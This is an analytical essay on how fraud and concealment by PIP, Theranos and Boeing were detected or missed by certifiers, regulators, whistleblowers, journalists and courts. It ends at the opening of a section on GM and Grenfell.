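Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported the criminal trial testimony of Jean-Christophe Born, one of the two inspectors. On 16 March they studied the design file and toured the production rooms, which looked entirely normal. The next day, from outside the company's site at La Seyne-sur-Mer, they saw drums labelled with a raw material they did not recognise. They walked through the gate to the drums, but in those few minutes somebody had removed the labels.

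The inspectors eventually found labels for Silop, an industrial silicone oil. Mas and the factory's head of development said the company had used it to make about a thousand samples. The inspectors estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant nine kilograms per sample. On 18 March Mas admitted in a statement that PIP used its own gel.

Afssaps informed the public prosecutor the day it found the drums and suspended the implants 12 days later, on 29 March. TÜV had suspended its certificate for them on 26 March, after Afssaps had begun preparing its ban. French courts later convicted Mas and four other executives.

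### Did the regulator catch it?

The French agency Afssaps proved the fraud after TÜV, whose certificate allowed PIP to sell the implants, had found nothing. But unlike the regulators who have spotted invented test data before anyone was hurt, Afssaps acted after patients had been injured and an informant had shown it what to look for. ANSM's *Implants mammaires en gel de silicone de la société Poly Implant Prothèse* (2010) gives the agency's three reasons for the inspection: the rise in ruptures, a tip-off, and fruitless exchanges with the manufacturer. Born told the court that he might not have found the gel without the photographs.

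Suspicion of the gel therefore began in early 2007, and suspicion of outright deception began by March 2009. Proof came on 17 and 18 March 2010, more than seven years after the fraud began. Whoever took the photographs may have known about the deception much earlier.

Mediapart has criticised Afssaps for reacting slowly. Marinetti waited more than 15 months for a reply, which the agency sent on 3 March 2010, and nearly four months passed between the tip-off and the inspection. PIP sold another 1,410 implants in France in 2010 before the ban.

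Afssaps says in its defence that before 2009 it had too few reports to show that PIP's implants were worse than others. Reports of many of the failures of 2008 and 2009 reached it only after the ban, and TÜV had never warned it of a problem. This is a reasonable defence for most of the period, though the agency concedes that it neither acknowledged the surgeon's warning nor asked any questions about it. But it doesn't explain why, in the winter of 2009, Afssaps spent its time asking PIP for documents when it had photographs of the wrong materials.

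### What the courts expected of TÜV

The criminal prosecutors treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's deception. Women with PIP implants and companies that had sold the implants sued TÜV anyway, and French courts disagreed about the case for a decade. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000. In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision and found that TÜV had met its obligations.

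In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the device directive in *Schmitt*, a separate case. According to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

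This standard is a little circular in a case like PIP's, because the best evidence was in the purchasing records, which TÜV had no general duty to read. The French Cour de cassation first dealt with the problem in October 2018, when it overturned the judgment that had cleared TÜV. As the government explained in an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the appeal judges should have asked whether TÜV would have seen from PIP's accounts that the company bought far too little gel. TÜV maintained that it could not have detected the fraud by doing the tasks the rules gave it.

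Two appeal courts then found against TÜV in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) ruled first, in February, and according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) its ruling covered more than 13,000 women. In May the Cour d'appel (2021) in Paris awarded some patients €6,000. TÜV objected that the Paris decision contradicted both the European ruling and a judgment from Versailles that January.

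The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault against TÜV in May 2023. It reasoned that the auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have seen the discrepancy, and that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The court also accepted that this visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, since PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected an audit. Simply asking NuSil about its deliveries would have confirmed the fraud.

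The judges did quash the award of damages, because the appeal court had held TÜV liable from April 2001. That was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit at which TÜV should have noticed it. They sent the question of when TÜV's liability began to a court in Lyon. In two further rulings, in January and June 2024, the court again held that a certifier could be liable for not making unannounced or evidence-based inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

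### Visits without warning

Afssaps was less confident than the judges about surprise visits, writing in 2012 that an unannounced inspection might not have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The events of March 2010 give some support to both views. Even with five days' notice, PIP left labelled drums where visitors could see them through a fence. But those visitors had a photograph, and an auditor without one could easily have overlooked the drums, because silicone oil would not seem out of place in a silicone factory.

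The agency nevertheless proposed regular unannounced inspections, every year for the riskiest devices, laboratory tests of samples, and a comparison of the quantities of raw materials and finished products. It also wanted inspectors to check what companies paid for their materials, since a low price can indicate a cheaper grade. The EU recommended unannounced inspections and the comparison of quantities in 2013, and wrote both into its device regulation in 2017.

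Comparing quantities would probably have been the more useful of the two measures in the PIP case. It doesn't depend on an inspector happening to see the right drums or labels, and the necessary figures were in PIP's own purchasing records. The Commission's 2025 proposal to allow unannounced visits only "for-cause" would bring back something close to the *Schmitt* standard, under which an auditor needs evidence before visiting without warning. TÜV argued throughout the litigation that it had no such evidence about PIP.

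## Theranos: employees, a reporter and laboratory inspectors

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that its small analyser could run any standard blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. It began testing customers of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, in autumn 2013. According to the federal prosecutors' account of the trial evidence, *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), the device never ran more than 12 kinds of test, and Theranos did most of its testing on other companies' machines.

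Like PIP, Theranos passed an inspection while evidence of its deception was in the building. An employee complained to a regulator the following year, but federal inspectors did not return until September 2015. By then a newspaper reporter had spent months interviewing former employees, and Theranos had threatened to sue them.

### Three approvals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency for public health insurance, also certifies laboratories that test patients' samples and inspects them about every two years. A laboratory has to validate each test and run quality controls, which are samples of known concentration. If the machine's reading for a control is too far off, the laboratory must find out why before it reports any patient's result.

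Laboratories must also take part in proficiency testing. An outside organiser sends samples without revealing the correct results, then grades the laboratory's results, usually against those of other laboratories with the same equipment. The laboratory must handle these samples exactly as it handles patients' samples.

The FDA clears medical devices before they go on sale, but at the time it generally did not enforce this requirement for tests that a laboratory had designed for its own use. Theranos relied on this policy. In a letter of 23 September 2015, the company called the tests on its device "laboratory developed tests" and pointed out that it had never distributed the device commercially (Theranos, 2015). Because the FDA had not required Theranos to prove that the analyser was accurate, the company had little need to deceive it about accuracy. However, the FDA considered the "nanotainer",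 the tiny tube that held blood from the fingertip, a class II (moderate-risk) device, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos* (2016). Theranos had clearance to use the tube for only one type of test.

### The room called Normandy

Theranos started running four patient tests on its own device, the Edison, in November 2013. CMS inspected the laboratory the next month, Fortune (2016) reported. The Edisons stood in a room that staff called Normandy, and the inspectors' route passed only other companies' machines, according to prosecutors.

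The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, reported that the evidence at Holmes's trial included an email she had sent staff about the "path" the inspectors would take and how to avoid certain areas. An employee had replied that paper would cover the bulletin boards. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director at the time, testified that the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, let nobody enter or leave the Normandy lab on inspection days. The inspectors found only minor faults.

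Holmes's lawyer suggested that the company had been protecting trade secrets. Rosendorff asked who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board. He also said that he had not hidden the room himself and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked. This concealment was much weaker than PIP's, because the inspectors only had to ask for a list of every machine used on patients. Theranos would then have had to show them the Edisons or lie outright.

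Reading the laboratory's quality reports might not have revealed the extent of the failures. One recorded problems with only 11 of more than 600 tests in the first quarter of 2014. Rosendorff, who remembered far more failures, told the court that "something was not squaring up". Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, gave a possible explanation in STAT's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. She said her quality controls kept failing, once until three in the morning, and colleagues deleted bad readings as outliers.

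The evidence on proficiency testing is less clear. NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* reports that Tyler Shultz, another young employee, found that Theranos used commercial equipment instead of the Edison for quality-control audits. This is partly defensible because no other laboratory had an Edison, so an organiser had no comparable results to grade it against, as with any new instrument. Theranos also said it used an alternative procedure. But if it submitted only results from commercial machines, the outside check tested those machines, whose accuracy was not in doubt, and not the Edison.

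After the later inspection, Theranos stressed that CMS had made no finding on proficiency-test cheating, a hidden laboratory or deleted data. The evidence that the company misled its inspectors therefore consists mainly of emails and the accounts of former staff. No jury had to decide whether it misled them. One jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges about patients, and another convicted Balwani on both sets of charges. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

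### Who knew, and whom they told

Some drug companies had doubts about Theranos long before its first patient. By 2009 Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable". Celgene compared Theranos's results with those of a conventional laboratory, found that they did not match, and told Theranos in April 2012 that it would keep to standard methods. Both firms had the expertise to judge the results, but they were deciding whether to buy from Theranos, and once they had decided against it they had little reason to call a regulator.

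That same year, an official at the Defense Department questioned the device's lack of FDA clearance, according to teaching slides from LSUHSC, a university health sciences centre in Louisiana. Holmes appealed to General James Mattis, who later joined her board.

Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, straight from university. He recalled in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025) that when his team tried the syphilis test on themselves, more than 20% got a false positive. The company approved the test anyway. On 11 April 2014 he emailed his concerns to Holmes, according to *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (KFF Health News, 2016). Balwani replied that Shultz was arrogant and ignorant, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, did not believe him either.

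Also in 2014, Shultz wrote under an alias to the New York State officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme that Theranos took part in. He complained that the company doctored research and ignored failed quality controls, according to Longreads (2016). This is the first known report by an employee to a regulator. It was specific and proved largely right, but no federal inspector visited the laboratory for well over a year.

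Cheung left in April 2014 and Rosendorff in November. Rosendorff kept evidence and thought about how to make it public. He had less evidence to convince a sceptic than one might expect, because as director he had signed validation reports for the Edison's tests, believing at the time that they met the legal requirements.

Early in 2015 Adam Clapper, a pathologist who wrote a blog about the industry, took his doubts about Theranos to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Clapper could see that the company's claims were implausible but had never been inside its laboratory. Carreyrou told Business Insider that a magazine profile of Holmes had already made him uneasy. Theranos had published no peer-reviewed data, and Holmes described the technology only vaguely. A few second-hand sources shared his doubts, but he needed someone who had worked there. After about two and a half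 weeks he reached the first, Rosendorff, whom he called "Beam" to protect him.

Other former employees followed, including Cheung and Shultz, who used a prepaid phone he had bought with cash. Carreyrou later said that he could not have broken the story without these three, and that corroboration from Shultz and Cheung was critical.

### Threats and legal bills

Holmes and Balwani learned of the investigation that spring. They tried to arrange for Carreyrou to have a finger-prick test instead of the usual vein draw, much as a manufacturer might prepare a special sample for a certifier. By May 2015 Balwani had correctly guessed all three sources in a text message to Holmes, who replied that she knew.

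Lawyers for Theranos were waiting out of sight when Shultz visited his grandfather's house. They wanted him to sign papers that in effect took back what he had said, and he refused. Private investigators followed him, and his parents told him they would sell their house to pay his lawyers if they had to. He and his family had spent more than $400,000 by late 2016, according to KQED. An employee whose family could not afford that might well have signed the papers.

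Rosendorff also ran up legal bills. Cheung had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and when Theranos sent her a letter threatening legal action, she went to a lawyer, who advised her to report what she knew to the federal regulator. She did so by September 2015. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees considering speaking out, says she had expected to stay anonymous until a 2016 lawsuit forced her to testify and made her name public.

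None of them appears to have done it for money. Some American laws allow informants a share of the penalties, but Shultz had received nothing by May 2025, about a decade after he filed a claim with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Inspectors and articles in the same autumn

Inspectors went into Theranos before the newspaper published its exposé. The dates come mostly from the prosecutors, CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) and Primack's *The Theranos mess* (2015).

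| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2015 | Theranos runs its last patient tests on its own device |
| August and September 2015 | FDA and CMS inspectors arrive unannounced |
| 15 October 2015 | The Wall Street Journal publishes Carreyrou's first article |
| 27 October 2015 | The FDA publishes its inspection reports |
| 20 November 2015 | CMS finishes its work on site |
| 25 January 2016 | CMS notifies Theranos of "immediate jeopardy" to patients |
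| March 2016 | CMS proposes sanctions, and Theranos voids all results from its device |
| July 2016 | CMS revokes the laboratory's certificate |

Carreyrou's reporting probably contributed to the CMS inspection, although the article itself can't have caused the inspections. His questions led Theranos to threaten Cheung, which prompted her to see a lawyer and then write to CMS. The agency called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey". A routine inspection was nearly due anyway, so her letter may have affected what the inspectors looked for more than when they came.

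Unlike Carreyrou, officials could also ask the company a question and expect an answer. In its letter of 23 September, evidently to a federal agency, Theranos responded to a request for a list of its testing machines. It added the names of the 12 tests it had run on its own device and the date it stopped running each one. Carreyrou had needed months and several frightened sources to establish roughly the same thing.

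But the letter was confidential, so patients had no way to find out in September. After the first article, Holmes still said on live television that Theranos's own device could run every test the company offered, when it was running none of them.

CMS uses "immediate jeopardy" for failings that have caused, or are likely to cause, serious harm or death (The Washington Post, *CMS*, 2016). At Theranos, the term applied to haematology, including a test of how fast blood clots (Dark Daily, 2016). Only about 0.5% of American laboratories had a deficiency in that field, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. None of the 12 tests that Theranos ran on the Edison was a clotting test, so the gravest finding must have concerned conventional equipment. A thorough inspector could therefore have made it without knowing about the Normandy laboratory.

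CMS also found that Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison until 15 May 2014, six months after the first patient tests, and had gone on reporting results after controls failed. In February 2016 the company proposed to void results only from periods when the control readings had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 30%. At 30%, roughly a third of readings would typically differ from the average by more than 30%, which is a very generous limit for a medical test.

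CMS rejected the company's response on 18 March. That month Theranos voided 50,000 to 60,000 results, all those the device had produced in 2014 and 2015. Kingshuk Das, the new laboratory director, had told Holmes that the device was giving women prostate test results that should appear only in men.

Suspicion of the laboratory itself thus dates from the winter of 2013 at the latest. It is harder to say when anyone had proof. Holmes conceded at her trial that the CMS findings confirmed what Cheung and Shultz had told her in early 2014, so the two employees arguably had proof nearly two years before the regulator recorded it.

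### What the newspaper added

Earlier journalism had made the deception worse. In September 2013 the Journal itself ran a favourable piece that Holmes had reviewed and approved. In June 2014 Fortune put her on its cover and printed her false statement that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies. She sent both articles to investors. The writers had relied on the company's own account, as certifiers often do, and, unlike certifiers, had no right to see the laboratory.

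Carreyrou's article informed people whom the employees and inspectors could not easily have told, including those at Walgreens. Walgreens had tracked the share of Theranos blood draws that were taken from a vein, and knew that it never fell below 40%, though Theranos had promised less than 10%. It had still believed that most tests ran on the Edison. Nine days after the article, it stopped opening new Theranos centres. The Journal could also withstand threats, and it published the article even though Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the paper, had invested in Theranos.

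A newspaper can sometimes investigate without insiders. Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive, wrote three days after the first article that his Theranos results differed markedly from those of Stanford Hospital. One person's results prove little, but a newspaper could have paid a few dozen people to be tested by both Theranos and a hospital. That would have shown whether Theranos's results were accurate, though not which machine had produced them.

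Theranos was in some ways an easy target for a reporter. It was famous, many unhappy employees had left, and anyone could understand the claim that one small machine did all the tests. No newspaper exposed PIP's gel before the French inspectors found it. A reporter is even less likely to hear of a deception that only a handful of current employees know about, partly because the company could quickly work out who had talked.

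## The Boeing 737 MAX: crashes, internal messages, and whether the FAA was deceived or captured

Several people at Boeing raised doubts about a new piece of the 737 MAX's flight-control software before the plane carried its first passengers in May 2017. None of them seems to have taken those doubts to a reporter or to the FAA, which had to approve the design. Most of the facts came out only after two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

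The FAA was also less clearly a victim than the certifiers in the Volkswagen and PIP cases. Boeing admitted in 2021 to conspiring to defraud the FAA. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture.

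### One sensor

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, and decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737, which dates from the 1960s, sits low, and the previous model's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft flew. When the nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift and the aircraft drops. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

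Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found them inadequate, and turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore send the nose down in normal flight, and MCAS could repeat the push for as long as the false readings lasted.

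Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, steep turns, which airline pilots almost never make. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. But the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and no longer needed a high g-force to activate, according to The Seattle Times.

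Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after this change. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers, later told the House committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had trusted the engineers' advice and approved MCAS without knowing some of the facts that the FAA also lacked.

### Who approved what

Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, where employees known as authorised representatives acted on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 the FAA had decided to retain approval of one important document, the safety analysis of the stabiliser, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted the analysis in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it and delegated its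 approval to Boeing.

A separate FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, determined how much training pilots would need to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted a computer course without simulator time. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had ordered 200, with an option on 191 more. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed to a computer course, which it expected to take about two hours.

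With approval split up like this, information about MCAS reached the FAA in pieces. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the agency had known of MCAS, but that Boeing had given the details to disconnected groups, none of which could easily have seen what the system might do. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had known all of the details, they would probably have asked for a special review and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

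### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the flight to Jakarta the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out that the crew could stop this by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

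The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. The second crew had no way of knowing what the flight to Jakarta had already revealed about the fault and how to deal with it.

An air crash is much more likely to expose a hidden flaw than a ruptured breast implant, because airliners carry flight recorders and specialists investigate every fatal accident. The French regulator never heard about most of PIP's early implant failures. Investigators soon identified MCAS as a major factor in the Lion Air crash, but the warnings Boeing and the FAA sent pilots on 6 and 7 November did not name it. FAA staff had mentioned it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing explained the system to its customers on 10 November, after airlines asked about it, and within days pilots' unions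 and newspapers made it public.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

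### What each group of investigators found

Accident investigators established how MCAS had contributed to the crashes. The Indonesian investigators also criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, because a crew that didn't know about it could mistake it for the older speed trim system, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. But the investigators' job was to explain the crashes, so they had no particular reason to ask who at Boeing had told the FAA what.

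On 17 March 2019 The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA understated how far MCAS could move the tail. Its reporter had spoken to current and former FAA engineers, and had asked Boeing and the FAA for comment a few days before the Ethiopian crash. With a little more time, the newspaper might have exposed the problem before that crash, though it is hard to say whether the FAA would have grounded the aircraft in response.

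Boeing employees also came forward, mostly after the crashes. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, had warned the programme's general manager in June 2018 that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, but his complaint was about rushed production, not MCAS. Whistleblowers also approached the House committee, and one supplied an internal survey from 2016. In it, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they complained about it.

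The committee opened its inquiry within days of the Ethiopian crash and investigated for 18 months. It held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews, and obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A legislature, like a court, can demand documents that a company would not volunteer. The FAA was not very forthcoming either, and after 17 months the committee still could not tell how much of its request the agency had answered.

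The Justice Department had also begun a criminal investigation. Boeing reportedly gave it revealing messages from a senior pilot in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but the FAA and Congress did not see them until October. Officials therefore acted before there was public proof of any deception. The two crashes gave regulators good reason to ground the aircraft, whether or not anyone had lied about it.

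### The evidence of deception

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic", because by then it was too late to stop the aircraft gaining too much speed. FAA guidance allows for a response within four seconds. Boeing staff repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. Boeing told the House committee it had found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA.

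One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, and the same documents put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. But test pilots are presumably quicker than most, and a safety analysis should cover slow pilots too. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but conceded that no rule had required the company to report the result, so the silence was probably not deception in the strict sense.

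The minutes of a 2013 meeting are better evidence of an intention to mislead. Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to keep the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing has replied that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system from regulators, but accuses the company of concealing it from pilots. Calling MCAS an addition to speed trim was technically correct, but it was also likely to discourage questions.

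The most disputed evidence concerns Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who dealt with the FAA on training. On 30 March 2016 Forkner asked the agency to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". An FAA official agreed, not knowing that about three hours earlier Boeing's managers had approved the stronger, low-speed version. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of the approval, and if he didn't, his request was an honest mistake.

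That November, Forkner found MCAS activating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague answered that nobody had told them of the change. The word "unknowingly" helps Forkner's case only for what he had said up to then. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the two models for training purposes. If he had understood what he saw in the simulator, this request looks much worse than the first one, because he now had a reason to correct the agency's understanding of MCAS.

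A second safety feature on the MAX, a cockpit alert, should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the broken alert and had told neither the FAA nor its customers. The acting head of the FAA later wrote that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. Boeing had therefore knowingly sold aircraft that did not match their certificate. However, an authorised representative had agreed to the delay, and as of September 2020 the committee knew of no FAA penalty.

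### An admission and an acquittal

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In return, the department deferred the prosecution.

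Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

The two results are compatible. The jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt of one man's intentions, while Boeing could accept a statement of facts to avoid a trial. Boeing's admission is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody had to defend those facts under cross-examination. The acquittal does not prove that Forkner was candid with the FAA, but it makes it harder to base the whole explanation on his conduct.

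The case against the company continued for another four years. The dates below come mainly from the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Boeing pleads not guilty to the charge whose facts it had admitted |
| May 2024 | The department finds that Boeing breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme against fraud |
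| July 2024 | Boeing and the department submit a plea agreement |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects it |
| May 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
| March 2026 | The appeal court rejects the families' challenges |

Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing, which had admitted misleading its certifier, must pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. According to Fortune (2025), it may also choose its own compliance consultant to check whether it has reformed, rather than face the independent monitor the court might have expected.

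The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that O'Connor found the families' objections compelling but ruled that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

On appeal, prosecutors said the government had weighed the families' views for years in deciding whether and how to prosecute Boeing, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). The appeals court held that the Justice Department had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the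 case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

The charge remains dismissed, although prosecutors can bring it again if Boeing breaches the new agreement. No jury has decided whether the company deceived the FAA. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the civil trials since then have been about compensation. One jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

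### The evidence of capture

Some FAA staff knew more than the official who approved the manual. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, while key certification engineers and the people responsible for training did not. Even the 2021 agreement with prosecutors recorded that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the change. The evaluation group might have learned of it from FAA colleagues.

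FAA managers had also overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove the copper foil in the 787's wings that helped protect the fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Boeing had already started building wings without the foil. One FAA official told the House committee that this was a way to game the system, since the company could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions. Specialists lost a similar argument over the MAX's rudder cable.

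Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, and formal disagreements of this kind are fairly rare. But in a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation from February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. The agency's aircraft certification office had also cut its enforcement actions by 90% between 2012 and 2019. The FAA had deliberately moved towards counselling and training for companies that broke the rules, but government auditors found that it hadn't checked whether the new policy worked.

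The FAA's behaviour after the Lion Air crash is the strongest evidence of capture. By then it knew about MCAS and the danger of a faulty sensor. In December 2018 Boeing also told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analyses after strengthening MCAS. The FAA did not consider any of this a breach of its rules. It later said it had lacked the data to justify a grounding, although its own forecast was for 15 more crashes.

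### Better detection or a more independent certifier

Deception is a poor explanation of the second crash. Boeing still had not told the FAA about the 10-second test, but the agency already knew enough to be alarmed. The FAA also maintained after both crashes that the aircraft had complied with its regulations, which would be odd if Boeing had defrauded it.

Regulatory capture doesn't explain the years before 2017 well. Boeing's employees would have had little reason to plan how to describe MCAS to outsiders if they had expected the FAA to approve whatever they sent. In 2014 the agency was still questioning Boeing's assumption that pilots would not need simulator training, which a captured agency seems unlikely to do. FAA specialists also understood the risks in the disputes over the 787's wings and the MAX's rudder cable and lost the argument, whereas most of them never knew enough about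 MCAS to object.

The four authorised representatives' knowledge of the simulator result is consistent with both explanations, because they were Boeing employees doing work the FAA had delegated to them. If they count as part of the FAA, the agency had the information and failed to use it. If they count as part of Boeing, they kept a dangerous finding from the agency.

On balance, the evidence suggests that deception, or at least a deliberate lack of candour, explains the training decision in 2016 and 2017. Capture, or something close to it, better explains why the MAX was still flying in March 2019. The FAA might also have been merely slow and badly organised. That would explain why information was scattered, but it wouldn't explain very well why managers sided with Boeing.

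Deception and capture call for different remedies. A certifier that is being deceived needs more information. It could require companies to report every test in which a pilot reacts too slowly, or run its own simulator tests of how ordinary airline pilots handle the failure. Either measure might well have led the Aircraft Evaluation Group to insist on more training. But more information would have done little good in December 2018, when the FAA had already calculated the likely deaths and left the aircraft in service.

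A captured agency needs to become more independent by delegating fewer tasks, making it harder for managers to overrule specialists, and giving less weight to a manufacturer's delivery schedule. Independence would not have been enough in 2016, because even an independent official could have approved the manual after hearing that MCAS activated only in extreme conditions.

In December 2020 Congress adopted parts of each remedy. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. But Boeing still pays those employees, and the expert panel's 2024 report showed that some of them still doubted they could speak up safely.

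## The GM ignition switch and the Grenfell Tower cladding: documents produced under compulsion

Boeing's internal messages came out because prosecutors and a congressional committee could demand them. Public inquiries and lawyers for injured people have similar powers, and used them in two cases where a company had kept quiet about a danger. General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Arconic sold cladding panels that had badly failed a fire test, including those on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in 2017.

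### Who can demand a company's files

Litigation discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. American lawyers can also question the other side's employees before the trial, in an interview called a deposition. Discovery is weak because the company's own lawyers search the files first and decide what fits the request. A judge can order them to produce more, but only if somebody realises something is missing.

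A US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, even when no injured person has a claim. It can also publish what it receives.

In Britain, a minister can set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. The inquiry's chairman can order people to give evidence, and anyone who ignores the order without a good excuse commits an offence. The inquiry cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. In the Grenfell case, the Attorney General also promised not to use witnesses' evidence against them in a later prosecution, which gave them less reason to stay silent.

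### Two switches with one part number

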